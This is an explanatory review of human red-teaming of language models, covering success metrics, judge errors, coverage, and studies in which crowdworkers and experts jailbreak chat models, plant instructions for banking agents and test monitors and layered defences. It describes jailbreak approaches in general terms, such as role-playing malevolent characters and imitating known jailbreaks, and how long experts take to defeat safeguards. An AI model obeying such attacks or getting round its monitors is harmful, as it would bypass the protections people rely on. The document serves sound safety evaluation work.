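# Human red-teaming of language models: why testers succeed or fail, and what helps them

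## What is human red-teaming, and how is success measured?

In human red-teaming, people deliberately try to make a language model fail so that its developers can find and measure its weaknesses before others do. These testers may be crowdworkers, hobbyists, subject specialists or security professionals. They write questions, hold conversations or plant text in documents, look at what the model returns, and try again. The model under test is called the target model, and each input or conversation is called an attempt.

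The official US definition of AI red-teaming, from the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) glossary, is "a structured testing effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system". In *Red-Teaming for Generative AI*, Feffer, Sinha and colleagues call the same wording in a 2023 presidential order vague. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes a red team as a group of evaluators who search for vulnerabilities, limitations or potential for misuse. It adds that testers can adapt to the system in front of them, which distinguishes red-teaming from a benchmark, a fixed set of test questions. Two global standards bodies, ISO and IEC, have been jointly preparing a technical specification on AI red-teaming since April 2025. Its scope includes definitions, so it may eventually settle the terms.

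### One attempt from start to finish

The clearest example of testers adapting to a model comes from a harmless task. In *Trick Me If You Can*, Wallace, Rodriguez and colleagues (2018) asked trivia enthusiasts to write questions for Quizbowl, a team quiz. Each Quizbowl question is a paragraph of clues running from obscure to obvious, and players may interrupt as soon as they know the answer. The new questions had to be ones that people could answer but that a question-answering program got wrong, or got right only late in the paragraph.

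In the researchers' walk-through, the writer wants a question whose answer is Johannes Brahms. The first draft of the opening clue names Karl Ferdinand Pohl, who showed Brahms the pieces behind his *Variations on a Theme by Haydn*. The program answers "Brahms" almost at once. The writer's screen shows the program's top five guesses and highlights the words that most influenced them. The writer sees that Pohl's name appears in Brahms's Wikipedia article and removes the name from the clue. The new clue gives only Pohl's post, archivist of the Vienna Musikverein, and a detail about who may really have written the theme, and the program answers "Chopin". The next clue contains the title of the piece, and the program answers correctly again. The writer translates the title into German, and the program fails to recognize it.

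The program may get a question wrong only because nobody could answer it. To check for this, Wallace and colleagues read sixty of the new questions and sixty ordinary championship questions to Quizbowl players. The players got 89.7% of the new questions and 84.2% of the ordinary ones right, a difference small enough to be chance.

That check covered a sample, whereas Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial NLI*, checked apparent failures one by one. They gave each crowdworker a short passage and a target label (definitely correct, definitely incorrect or neither). The worker had to write a statement that fit the label, given the passage, but that the model would label wrongly. After each try, the worker saw the probability that the model gave to each label. If the model was right, the worker could write another statement, up to five tries per passage in the first round and ten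 in later rounds. If the model was wrong, two other people judged the statement, and a third broke the tie if they disagreed. The researchers threw out examples on which the writer and verifiers still differed. Researchers call a set-up in which testers see the target model's response at once and can revise a "model in the loop".

### Errors and violations

Both of those studies asked testers to find errors, meaning wrong answers to questions that people can answer. In much red-teaming of chat models, testers instead look for violations, which are outputs that the model's rules forbid.

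In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues describe an early large exercise of this second kind, run at the AI company Anthropic. They asked 324 American crowdworkers to make an AI assistant behave badly. Each worker wrote a short plan, then held a conversation, usually of one to four turns. At each turn the worker saw two possible replies from the model and picked the more harmful one. This doubled the chances of catching a bad output and produced training data. The researchers deliberately left "harmful" undefined. At the end, workers rated the success of their own attempts from 0 (not successful) to 4 (very successful).

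A stranger can check a quiz error against an answer key without knowing what the writer was trying to do, but a violation has at best a written policy, and people can disagree about whether a given output breaks it. Developers also train chat models specifically to refuse, whereas the quiz program could resist a reworded clue only by recognising more ways of describing Brahms. A method that helps testers find errors may therefore do little for testers who want violations. The evidence on errors and the evidence on violations also come from separate research traditions with different aims.

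### Origins

Feffer and colleagues trace the idea of red-teaming back hundreds of years, to warfare and religious settings. They date the term "red team" to the 1960s at the latest, when the US military used it in modelling the Soviet Union's behaviour (the blue team stood for the United States). In computer security, a red team models an adversary and identifies where a system is open to attack. In *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue that the move to AI has narrowed the practice from an exercise in critical thinking to a search for flaws in individual models.

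Language researchers developed a similar practice separately. From about 2018, groups such as Wallace's and Nie's recruited people to write examples that current systems would get wrong, mainly because existing test sets had become too easy and models were passing them by relying on superficial patterns. Nie and colleagues compare their writers to "white hat" hackers, who look for flaws in a system to help fix them. Large-scale crowd testing of chat models followed in 2022, when Ganguli and colleagues released 38,961 red-teaming attempts. An earlier public collection of adversarial conversations contained about 5,000.

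### The measures

The most common measure is the attack success rate.

**attack success rate = attempts that produced a failure ÷ all attempts**

This looks simple enough. But Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, point out that published rates usually count something else, namely the share of *goals* that were met, and that researchers differ in how many tries they allow per goal. If a single try works with probability p, the chance that at least one of K independent tries works is

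**1 − (1 − p)^K**

A goal with a 1% chance per try is then about 98% likely to fall within 392 tries. The number comes from a real comparison: one research team sampled 392 responses per prompt for its own attack and a single response for the rival attack, then declared its own more effective. Chouldechova and colleagues also took 160 prompts on which another team had reported 31% success against Llama 2 7B Chat, an older open model from Meta, with one response to each prompt. They drew fifty responses per prompt at a high randomness setting, used no attack technique at all, and got 83%. (The two teams used different judges, so the comparison is a rough one.)

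Human testers learn from each response, so their attempts are not independent and the formula is only a loose guide to their results. The choice of denominator still matters, because a tester who may keep going until something works will have a higher success rate per goal than per attempt.

The judge, meaning whoever or whatever decides that an output counts as a failure, is another source of trouble. Let α be the true share of failures, TPR the share of real failures that the judge catches, and FPR the share of acceptable outputs that the judge wrongly flags. Then the success rate to expect is

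**TPR × α + FPR × (1 − α)**

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two models that each fail half the time, and a judge that labels about 80% of each model's outputs correctly. The expected attack success rates can still be 60% for one model and 46% for the other. This happens if the judge catches 90% of the first model's failures and wrongly flags 30% of its acceptable outputs, but catches 76% of the second model's failures and wrongly flags 16% of its acceptable outputs. The problem is worse when failures are rare. If a model fails 1% of the time and the judge wrongly flags 5% of acceptable outputs, most of the reported failures are not failures.

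One remedy is to have other people confirm each failure.

**validated error rate = validated failures ÷ all attempts**

Checking apparent failures can greatly reduce their number. Over the three rounds run by Nie and colleagues, the model disagreed with the writer's label on 18.54% of examples, and verifiers confirmed the writer's label in only about half of those cases (9.52% of all examples). When testers try to elicit policy violations, achieving their goal may not actually violate the policy. Chouldechova and colleagues read ten prompts that an earlier study had classified as forbidden political activity, and judged that a model would clearly break OpenAI's policy by complying with only one of them. They judged seven to be borderline and two to be clearly fine.

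Neither rate takes account of effort, which is what someone planning a testing exercise has to pay for.

**time per validated failure = total testing time ÷ validated failures**

The time per validated failure is roughly the time per attempt divided by the validated error rate, so testers who work slowly can still find failures faster if more of their attempts succeed. In *Models in the Loop* (Bartolo, Thrush and colleagues, 2021), some crowdworkers wrote ordinary reading-comprehension questions, while others worked with a model in the loop and earned a bonus for each validated question that it got wrong. The ordinary questions were quicker to write, at a median of 57.2 seconds against 61.5. But their validated error rate was 0.63%, against 1.86% for the others, and the time per validated failure was 11,537 seconds (over three hours) against 4,863 (about 81 minutes). Bartolo and colleagues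 define this last measure as a median, so it does not exactly equal the time per question divided by the error rate. Judging the two methods by speed per question would favour the one that takes more than twice as long to find a failure.

The last of the main measures concerns breadth.

**coverage = categories with at least one success ÷ categories on the list**

*AutoPI* (2026), a study of attacks that hide instructions in material an AI agent reads, applies this formula to a list of attack techniques and recommends reporting the result beside the success rate. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025) uses "coverage" more broadly, to mean a comprehensive view of a model's whole "harm surface". That is closer to what a developer wants to know, but it can't be calculated as a fraction because nobody has a full list of possible harms, so in practice coverage is measured against a list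 that someone has chosen. Coverage also depends heavily on which risks the organisers ask testers to look for. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) treats it as largely a design decision, since the risk area named in the instructions changed what testing found about as much as the choice of target model did. A category with no findings may mean that the model is robust or that nobody tried very hard there, so the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns against reading an absence of findings as low risk.

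A tester can have a high success rate but low coverage. Suppose one tester makes 100 attempts and succeeds 40 times, always in the same one of ten risk categories, while another makes 100 attempts and succeeds 10 times across eight categories. The first has a success rate of 40% and coverage of 10%, while the second has a success rate of 10% and coverage of 80%. An organiser who pays per success will get more work like the first tester's. Feffer and colleagues describe a similar case, in which testers with limited time kept probing one risk area because harmful outputs were easy to produce there.

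Some researchers add measures to catch what these four miss. *Learning-Based Automated Adversarial Red-Teaming for Robustness Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2025), which studies automated testing, counts only *unique* validated finds per unit of time. It also reports how severe they are, how many are false alarms when experts audit a sample, how reliably a failure recurs on a fresh trial, and how much it differs from failures already on record. All of these measures would make sense for human testers too.

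### A worked example: seven experts and 144 hours

Zhang, Baroian and colleagues (2026), in *Render Before Reading*, studied a defence for AI agents that turns untrusted text into an image before the model reads it. They recruited seven experienced red-teamers through a specialist company to test it. The testers tried to make an agent working on banking tasks do something its user had not asked for, and could see its replies and the software tools it called. They were looking for violations, but their success could be judged against something close to an answer key, because the benchmark includes a program that checks whether the unwanted action took place.

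| Quantity | Figure |
|---|---|
| Total testing time | 144 hours |
| Cost | about US$20,000 |
| Submissions | 2,894 |
| Successes | 386 |
| Success rate | 386 ÷ 2,894 ≈ 13% |
| Time per success | 144 × 60 ÷ 386 ≈ 22 minutes |
| Cost per success | 20,000 ÷ 386 ≈ $52 |

These figures are useful for planning, and few studies give enough detail to calculate them. The 13% needs careful interpretation, though, because it combines results for easy and hard targets, and for defended and undefended models. A submission counted as a success if it worked against at least one model, with the untrusted text delivered either as text or as an image.

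For each of 42 combinations of a banking task and an attacker's goal, Zhang and colleagues also checked whether any of the 386 successful submissions worked. With the untrusted text left as text, at least one worked for 41 combinations on Claude Haiku 4.5, a small model from Anthropic, and for 6 on the larger Claude Opus 4.7. The same submissions therefore give a success rate of 13%, 98% or 14%, depending on the denominator and the target model. Time per success against Opus alone was probably well above 22 minutes, but the totals do not split the hours by model.

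A bigger gap is that some of the 386 successful submissions may be variations on a single idea. If they came from 40 distinct weaknesses (a made-up number), each weakness would have cost $500 and taken 3.6 hours to find. For a developer who wants to fix the weaknesses, that is very different from the cost per submission. The count also doesn't reflect severity. Getting the agent to reveal which music service a customer subscribes to counts the same as getting it to send money to the attacker. All 42 combinations came from one simulated banking environment. The benchmark also has office, travel and messaging tasks, which the seven experts didn't try.

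## How often do testers succeed, and why do most attempts fail?

Published success rates for human testers range from 0.2% of attempts to 63%. Skill accounts for some of that spread, but the target, the task and the rule for counting a success probably account for more.

The 63% comes from *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026). Twenty people who are targets of stereotyping each spent up to 45 minutes trying to get harmful replies from a model. Of their 82 attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The 0.2% comes from workers OpenAI recruited to attack a specially hardened model while a second model checked its answers. In a 2022 exercise at Anthropic, Ganguli and colleagues found a success rate of about 35%, and they described their methods in enough detail to show how such a figure arises.

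### The 2022 exercise at Anthropic

The 324 crowdworkers faced four types of target, each in three sizes (2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model):

- a plain language model, with one sample conversation to make it act as an assistant
- a prompted model, with fourteen sample conversations showing helpful, honest and harmless behaviour
- a rejection-sampling model, which drew sixteen replies, ranked them with a separate scoring model and showed the worker only the two least harmful
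- a model that the researchers had trained by reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to produce replies that the scoring model rated highly

The researchers assigned targets at random and did not tell workers which one they had. They trained the scoring model on workers' choices between replies by the largest prompted model, which is why 17,739 of the 38,961 attempts went to that target.

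Workers succeeded about 35% of the time by their own ratings. Ratings clustered at the two ends of the scale, with more at "not successful" than at "very successful". Workers could finish at least two sets of five conversations an hour, so each conversation took six minutes or less, and they had a self-rated success about every 17 minutes. Participants in the stereotyping study also needed about 17 minutes per success, because their attempts succeeded nearly twice as often but took nearly twice as long.

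About 50 of the workers made roughly 80% of the attempts, so the 35% figure describes this small group better than it describes a typical worker. Ganguli and colleagues also estimated how good each worker was at eliciting harmful replies, and found that some were particularly effective. Adjusting for these differences did not change the main comparisons between targets.

Rejection sampling made the model hardest to attack at every size. Prompting the model with fourteen sample conversations made no discernible difference, which surprised the researchers because the same prompt had worked well on a fixed set of test inputs. RLHF models became harder to attack as they grew, according to the scoring model, but the workers' own ratings showed no clear trend with size. The scoring model's result is hard to weigh because the researchers had trained the RLHF models to get high scores from it.

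People also didn't agree very well on what counted as a success. Three reviewers each reread 1,000 of the conversations and rated them on the workers' five-point scale. Ganguli and colleagues measured agreement with Fleiss's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for chance-level agreement. Kappa was 0.32 among the reviewers and the original worker, 0.49 after they reduced the scale to success or failure, and 0.55 for the three reviewers alone on that simpler scale. Different raters could easily have produced a figure other than 35%.

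Measured success rates also depend on which automatic judge scores the responses. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) compares eight judges on the same 1,040 responses to an automated attack. By human labels, the success rate was 4.2% for one target and 5.0% for the other, while the judges' figures ranged from 1.9% to 7.7%. All eight judges agreed on 928 responses. They disagreed on the other 112, which included 39 of the 48 responses that people had labelled as successes.

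Public claims of success are also hard to judge. In June 2026 a researcher claimed to have broken Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Kovacs reported in SecurityWeek that Anthropic examined the examples and concluded that Fable 5 had not produced some of them and that the others contained only general, publicly available information. Anthropic has an interest in that conclusion, but outsiders who have only screenshots can't easily tell who is right.

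The 2022 crowd also left large gaps in coverage. The target models had been trained on Python code, yet Ganguli and colleagues saw no attempts to make them write harmful programs. The researchers had kept the instructions open to encourage creativity, and say that mentioning code might have prompted such attempts. In their own informal tests, they found a class of attack missing from the crowd's data, in which the tester asks the model to play a malevolent character. Some workers did ask for instructions for making bombs or drugs, but the researchers could not tell whether those workers knew enough chemistry to judge the answers.

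### What has changed in the targets

In 2022, the strongest defence that workers faced was a scoring model that chose among sixteen replies. Companies now put several layers of defence around a model. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests these defences by attacking them. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* attributes recent progress to safety training, monitors that check conversations as they happen, and more effort to find and quickly fix weaknesses.

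Because of the last of these, a jailbreak (an input that gets a model to do what its rules forbid) that worked for one tester last year is a poor guide to what will work now. In its system card for GPT-5.6, a safety report published with the model, OpenAI describes reproducing each reported jailbreak, adding a mitigation and testing again. The company also used more than 700,000 hours of graphics-processor time to search for jailbreaks automatically. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes retesting the next model against jailbreaks from earlier testing periods.

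In *IH-Challenge*, Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026) at OpenAI measured how much this hardening reduces human success. They trained a small model, GPT-5-Mini, to obey its operator's instructions when a user's message conflicts with them. During training, an attacking model kept writing new conflicting messages and revising them against the latest version of the target. The researchers had 127 remote workers in the United States, with qualifications from high school diplomas to PhDs, attack the model before and after this training. A typical task was to make the model reveal a PIN it had been instructed to keep secret, and a program checked the result.

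| Target | Average attempts per task | Tasks with a success | Success per attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-Mini | 33 | 36.2% | 1.5% |
| After training | 52 | 11.7% | 0.4% |
| After training, with a monitor | 43 | 7.1% | 0.2% |

The 36.2% in the first row is close to the 35% from 2022, but this time testers made 33 attempts per task to reach it. The tasks were different, so comparing the two figures isn't a reliable measure of progress since 2022.

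### The best-measured cause of failure: a target trained on the obvious attacks

When Guo and colleagues changed the target's training, human success fell by two thirds. An older randomised trial, reported in *Improving Question Answering Model Robustness with Synthetic Adversarial Data Generation* (2021), gives similar evidence about errors rather than violations. It compared four versions of a reading-comprehension model. All four were trained on a standard set of questions. Three were also trained on questions that people had written to fool earlier models, and two of those three were trained on machine-written questions too. The program that generated the machine-written questions had been trained on both the standard questions and the human attacks.

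The researchers assigned crowdworkers at random to one of the four versions, without telling them which. Workers earned 20 cents a question and a 50-cent bonus for each validated question that the model got wrong, and an expert checked every apparent failure. Nobody could write more than 50 questions. To stop prolific workers from dominating the result, the researchers calculated an error rate for each worker and then averaged the rates:

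**averaged validated error rate = mean over workers of (validated failures ÷ questions asked)**

| Training data | Averaged validated error rate | Time per question | Approximate time per validated failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard questions | 20.7% | 97 s | 8 min |
| Plus human attacks | 17.6% | 96 s | 10 min |
| Plus 314,811 machine-written questions | 8.8% | 113 s | 28 min |
| Plus a further 1.5 million from other passages | 12.3% | 85 s | 15 min |

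(The last column divides the time per question by the error rate over all questions, which differs slightly from the averaged rate.)

The error rate fell from 20.7% to 8.8%, and the time per validated failure more than tripled. But the human attacks alone lowered the error rate by only about three points. Most of the improvement came after a program used them to generate hundreds of thousands of new questions. However, the version with the extra 1.5 million questions was easier to fool than the version without them. The trial also had no version trained on an equal number of ordinary machine-written questions, so some of the gain may come from additional training in general. With only 30 to 40 workers per version, the smaller differences in the table could be due to chance.

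Fewer known jailbreaks worked on newer Anthropic models in tests by 0DIN, a firm that pays people for reports of weaknesses in AI systems. *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11* (Hall, 2026) reports that 130 worked on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. Hall treats the 11 as a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to Fable 5 before 0DIN had finished testing. The tests covered only attacks that 0DIN already knew, so a model that resists all of them could still be open to new ones.

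### Causes with partial measurements

**Random variation in outputs.** Chat models choose their words partly at random, so a model may refuse a prompt once and comply with it the next time. Chouldechova and colleagues got an 83% success rate just by resampling, which shows how large the effect can be. None of these studies measured how often human testers give up on a prompt because of one unlucky refusal. If a prompt works one time in ten, a tester who tries it only once will discard it 90% of the time, and it takes seven tries to have a better than even chance of seeing it work.

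**Evasive answers.** The random assignment in 2022 gives good evidence that rejection sampling made attacks fail, but the reason is less certain. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression from reading the conversations that these models tended to be harmless by being evasive. Evasion could plausibly hurt testers both by withholding the harmful output and by giving them few clues about what to try next. The quiz writer in the Brahms example learned something from each wrong guess, whereas a tester learns little from a vague change of subject.

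Evasion probably explains fewer failures today. The hardened model that Guo and colleagues tested did not simply refuse more. Its score on harmless requests written to look forbidden rose from 0.79 to 1.00, though it fell from 0.91 to 0.90 on a similar outside test. OpenAI likewise found GPT-6 Astra less likely than its predecessors to refuse harmless requests.

### Causes that remain inferences

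**Testers may not know how the target decides what to refuse.** The workers of 2022 did not know what kind of model they were attacking. Someone attacking a modern system may also not know whether a refusal came from the model or from one of the monitors around it, and the two call for different changes to the attempt. Professional testers evidently value knowing more. OpenAI gave AISI's team versions of its models with some guardrails removed, its internal policy guidance on biological misuse, and the written reasoning of its safety monitors. It also switched off selected defences so that the team could test the others separately. OpenAI said it shared the monitors' reasoning to help the team find vulnerabilities more efficiently. That expectation is sensible, but no second team worked without the access for comparison, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

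Some workers in 2022 wrote a single request for an insult with blanks in it, then submitted it repeatedly with different words in the blanks. Their pay depended on the number of conversations they completed, which rewarded this repetition. Ganguli and colleagues considered the results low-quality data but did not count them or compare their success rate with that of other attempts. Repetition could raise or lower the success rate, depending on whether the template works. It more clearly reduces coverage, because fifty versions of one request explore very little.

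Some attempts may fail because testers stop too early. Most conversations in the 2022 study by Ganguli and colleagues lasted one to four turns, while those in the stereotyping study averaged 6.7 and reached 26. The stereotyping study had a higher success rate, but the two studies also had different testers, targets and judges, so the difference may not be due to persistence. Longer conversations can evidently work against the tester too. In the sample conversations published for the 2022 study's two best-defended types of model, the assistant answered at first but became more reluctant as the requests grew worse.

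Comparing persistent testers with others would not show whether persistence helps, because people keep trying when a target is difficult. Guo and colleagues' testers, for example, made more attempts per task against the hardened model and succeeded less. A proper test would randomly assign some testers to stop early and others to continue, and none of these studies did that.

### Why systems fall when most attempts fail

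*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) reports on a prize competition whose entrants collectively got past every defended system. This is compatible with average success rates of 1% or 2% per attempt, such as the 1.86% for unaided crowdworkers in Bartolo and colleagues' study, because a system is broken as soon as one attempt works. If each attempt has an independent 2% chance of success, the earlier formula for repeated tries gives about a 10% chance of at least one success in five attempts, and about a 98% chance in 200 (1 − 0.98^200).

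Hardening a model lowers each attempt's chance of success, so an attacker needs more attempts. OpenAI's automated attacker, which plants instructions in material that an agent reads, failed on 99.79% of queries to GPT-6 Astra, up from 96.23%. At the new rate, 200 independent queries would have about a 34% chance of at least one success, and 1,000 would have about an 88% chance. OpenAI now accounts for repeated attempts when it reports some of its jailbreak tests, counting the model as successful only if it gives no unsafe help in any of n attempts.

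The same arithmetic applies to people. Guo and colleagues usually assigned 17 testers to each combination of target and task type. If each tester independently had an 11.7% chance of success, at least one of the 17 would succeed 88% of the time. With the monitor added and a 7.1% chance each, the group's chance would still be 71%. *Breaking Guardrails, Facing Walls* (Bozdemir, Bertollo and Burgess, 2025) reports a similar gap between individual and group success in a ten-day contest held in September 2025. About 98% of the 217 active entrants solved the introductory challenge, but only about 34%, or more than seventy people, solved the last and hardest one.

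Because real attempts are not independent, the formula can be wrong in either direction. It overestimates the attacker's chances when some goals are much harder than others. Suppose 4% of attempts succeed on half the goals in a contest, and the other half are impossible. The average is still 2%, but after 200 attempts at each goal, the attacker will have achieved only about half of them. The formula can also overestimate the chances when every attempt uses the same idea, because if the idea can't work, repeating it 200 times won't help.

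If attempts were independent, the figures from Guo and colleagues imply that 52 attempts on the hardened model, each with a 0.4% chance of success, would succeed on about 19% of tasks. Testers succeeded on only 11.7%. For the original model, the same calculation gives 39%, and testers succeeded on 36.2%. The comparison is crude because the figures are averages over people who made different numbers of attempts, but a shortfall would be expected if some tasks were far harder than others.

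Learning has the opposite effect. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) describes another public contest, in which entrants saw the result of each attack at once and could refine it, so someone's hundredth attempt may be much better than their first. The organisers added one target, OpenAI's o3, late in the month-long contest, and they warn that this may have inflated the success rate against it. Presumably entrants had already refined their attacks against other models.

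A low success rate per attempt is weak evidence of safety unless it is reported with the number and variety of attempts. An organiser who wants to find weaknesses should probably add testers with different ideas before asking the current ones for more attempts of the same kind.

### How long skilled testers now need

AISI's timings are the most useful recent ones, though they concern a harder goal than most of those above. Its team looks for universal jailbreaks, methods that work across a wide range of forbidden requests and that someone could use repeatedly through a long harmful project. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk on the team's work, Davies contrasts these with getting a model to say something toxic once.

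AISI tested defences against biological misuse on two leading systems released six months apart in 2024 and 2025. Its experts needed 10 minutes to get past the defences of the earlier system and more than 7 hours for the later one. The tester only had to find and use a publicly known weakness in the earlier system, but the later one required a new jailbreak. AISI expects that a novice would take far longer than its experts. By the second test, it had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

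The 7-hour figure is for one of the most heavily defended subjects in a well-defended system. AISI found that testers could break the same model much faster on other subjects, and that basic, widely available jailbreaks still worked on some recent systems. More capable models were not reliably harder to break. Across the models in a public contest, scores on a standard science test explained only about 10% of the variation in resistance to attack. AISI attributes the differences mainly to how much effort companies put into their defences.

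Timings from 2026 are of the same order. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (May 2026) reports that Davies's team needed about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest chatbot. The article also describes a test in which the team used an algorithm to send a system thousands of questions and prompts until one worked, so hours of expert time now produce many more attempts than a crowdworker could type.

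Some recent models have resisted attack. The research organisation FAR.AI estimated the cost of getting reliable help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four models. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300, while Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol resisted. A month earlier, Hall had counted 11 working jailbreaks for Fable 5. Both results can be right, because a jailbreak can work on some forbidden requests without giving reliable help with a serious attack, and Anthropic may have fixed some of the 11 in the meantime. In September, Anthropic reported no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak for the next version, Fable 5.1.

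## Does familiarity with the task help?

Experienced testers do better than beginners in the few studies that compare them, but none shows that experience is the reason. People who are good at a task tend to keep doing it, and organisers tend to recruit people who already seem good at it. For example, Ganguli and colleagues found that some crowdworkers were particularly effective at eliciting harmful replies, but those workers may have learned the skill or started out with it.

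"Familiarity" also covers several different things:

- practice at the testing task, including its interface and its rule for scoring a success
- knowledge of the target model and how it tends to respond
- knowledge of the subject that the questions are about
- lived experience of the harm that the test is looking for

A tester often has several of these at once. A clinician who has spent a month testing a medical chatbot has the first three, and any of them could explain why the clinician finds more failures than a newcomer.

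### Practice at the task

The most detailed record of people practising comes from a 2022 workshop competition. Romero Diaz, Anioł and Culnan (2022), in *Collecting high-quality adversarial data for machine reading comprehension tasks*, describe their entry in its first track. They had to write 100 questions about short passages, aiming to make a strong reading-comprehension model answer wrongly. All three have postgraduate degrees in linguistics and language processing. The model stayed the same throughout, so any improvement had to come from the writers or the passages.

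When one person worked alone, the share of questions that fooled the model rose from 0 in the first session to 0.44, 0.50 and 0.61 in the next three. This rise may not reflect learning, because the solo sessions produced only 49 questions in all, and sessions with two people showed no trend (0.57, 0.60, 0.58 and 0.62). The writers could also skip any passage that looked hopeless, and they didn't count the ones they skipped. If they became choosier over time, their success rate would have risen even if their questions were no better. Choosing passages well is also a skill, but it is of little use to a developer who needs to test a fixed set of documents.

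Practice also taught the team how the scoring worked. The platform marked the model's answer as correct if it shared enough words with the writer's answer, so incomplete answers often counted as correct. The team noticed this, realised that the model strongly tended to give short answers, and began asking questions that needed long ones. The tendency towards short answers was a real weakness in the model, but the team says that many of its successful questions were unnatural and would probably not help in real situations.

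Testers working in groups were hardly faster than those working alone. A success took about 26 minutes of one person's time, 46 minutes of combined time in pairs and 74 minutes in threes, so the elapsed time was between 23 and 26 minutes whatever the group's size. Before seeing the results, each member rated how confident they were that a question would fool the model. Different members' ratings were only weakly to moderately correlated, so three specialists with similar training evidently had rather different ideas about which questions would fool the model.

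Romero Diaz and colleagues recommend giving testers trial runs before data collection starts, as the competition's organisers did, so that testers can form first guesses about the model's weaknesses. They also suggest keeping a running list of strategies and how well each one works. This is probably good advice, and trial runs take little effort, but the advice is based on three people's experience, and no team went without trial runs for comparison.

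*Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* by Kim, Jo and colleagues, the study with the 63% success rate, also reports that participants learned quickly. Most stalled in their early attempts, then improved markedly after producing a first harmful output. Some of that improvement is an artefact of the comparison, because every attempt before a person's first success is by definition a failure. A tester with a constant 60% chance of success per attempt would appear to jump from 0% to 60%. A fairer test would compare everyone's first attempt with everyone's third, regardless of earlier success.

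### Training in writing good questions

Trivia experts, who have years of practice at a closely related task, wrote acceptable questions more often than college students did in *How the Advent of Ubiquitous Large Language Models both Stymie and Turbocharge* (Sung, Mondal and Boyd-Graber, 2024). Volunteer teams from the two groups wrote 399 questions using an interface that showed several models' answers and the passages behind them. Of the trivia experts' questions, 57% were acceptable, compared with 38% of the students'.

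The unacceptable questions were often vague. One asked for a video game film featuring one of the "most popular" icons in video games, which is a matter of opinion. Strong models probably make this worse, because a writer who cannot find a real weakness can still beat the model by writing a question that nobody could answer. In a contest using 184 of the questions after editing, every human team and every machine failed on 73 of them, though some of those may have been hard rather than unanswerable.

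To separate hard questions from bad ones, Sung and colleagues used item response theory, a method from educational testing. It models the chance that a person or program i answers question j correctly as

**P = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−γⱼ(βᵢ − θⱼ)))**

where βᵢ is the answerer's skill, θⱼ is the question's difficulty and γⱼ is its discriminability, meaning how strongly the question rewards skill. A good hard question has high difficulty and high discriminability, so the best players still have a clear advantage on it. A vague question can also have high difficulty, but its discriminability is low because skill hardly helps.

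The 57% and 38% figures concern the quality of the questions, so the gap between them doesn't show that trivia writers fooled the models more often. People also weren't randomly assigned to become trivia writers. *Is your benchmark truly adversarial?* (2024), which describes recruitment for a similar project, repeats earlier advice to look for question writers who are "talented and eager" and have specific goals. Recruiting on that basis selects for talent and motivation as well as training. *Which of These Best Describes Multiple Choice Evaluation with LLMs?* (2025) adds that people who can write good adversarial questions are hard to find.

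An organiser deciding whether to spend a day training a hundred ordinary testers has a strong reason to find out which of these explains the trivia writers' advantage, though one who can hire trivia writers doesn't need to know.

### Knowledge of the target model

Early red-teamers learned about models mostly from each other. For *Summon a Demon and Bind It*, Inie, Stray and Derczynski (2023) interviewed 28 people in December 2022 and January 2023, just after ChatGPT came out. The interviewees included security researchers, artists, students and someone who did inventory at a cannabis farm. They picked up ideas on Twitter, Reddit, Discord and Slack, changed them a little and posted the results. One compared this exchange to improvised theatre, with a dozen or so active people playing with the same idea.

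Even professionals relied on the same methods as ordinary users. One member of a corporate team said they started with an academic framework for attacking machine-learning systems, found that it did not carry over to models that produce text, and went back to doing what "every Twitter user" had been doing for months. Most interviewees kept what they had learned in screenshots, scattered notes and memory. They had no organised record of their prompts or the outputs, though many thought they should have one.

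Knowledge of which prompts worked went out of date quickly because companies kept updating their models, so a prompt that worked one day might fail the next. General habits of testing probably last longer than particular prompts, but the interviews by Inie and colleagues cannot show how much either helps. The researchers began with the most active people in online discussions and asked them to suggest others, so people who had tried the same methods, failed and lost interest were unlikely to be included.

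Yu, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Don't Listen To Me*, directly compared 46 "novices" with 46 "experts". They recruited volunteers and grouped them by how they rated their own knowledge of jailbreaking from 1 to 10, with novices at 5 or below and experts at 6 or above. All had used ChatGPT before, and all were asked to get GPT-3.5 to write a believable fake news story in as much detail as possible. Half of each group could use ChatGPT to help write their prompts.

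Experts tended to get more detailed stories and to succeed more times, while some novices never got past a refusal. But many novices succeeded, and Yu and colleagues conclude that people often did so regardless of expertise. Their t-test (p = 0.12) compares people with and without ChatGPT's help, so it doesn't show whether the difference between experts and novices could be due to chance.

The experts may have done better partly because they knew which approaches to skip. Simply asking for the fake story never worked, but 39 of 46 novices tried it, compared with 11 of 46 experts. Twenty-one of the novices then made minor changes to the request, which didn't work either. An organiser could warn novices about both approaches in a sentence or two.

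Forty-one of the experts imitated known jailbreaks, often down to the keywords. The novices' prompts were more varied and included a type of excuse that was new to the researchers, who had already categorized 448 existing jailbreaks. Everyone who used the new excuse got at least one detailed story. So experts may succeed more often, while novices add more to coverage. Imitating known jailbreaks is probably less of an advantage now than it was with GPT-3.5, because developers now train their models against them.

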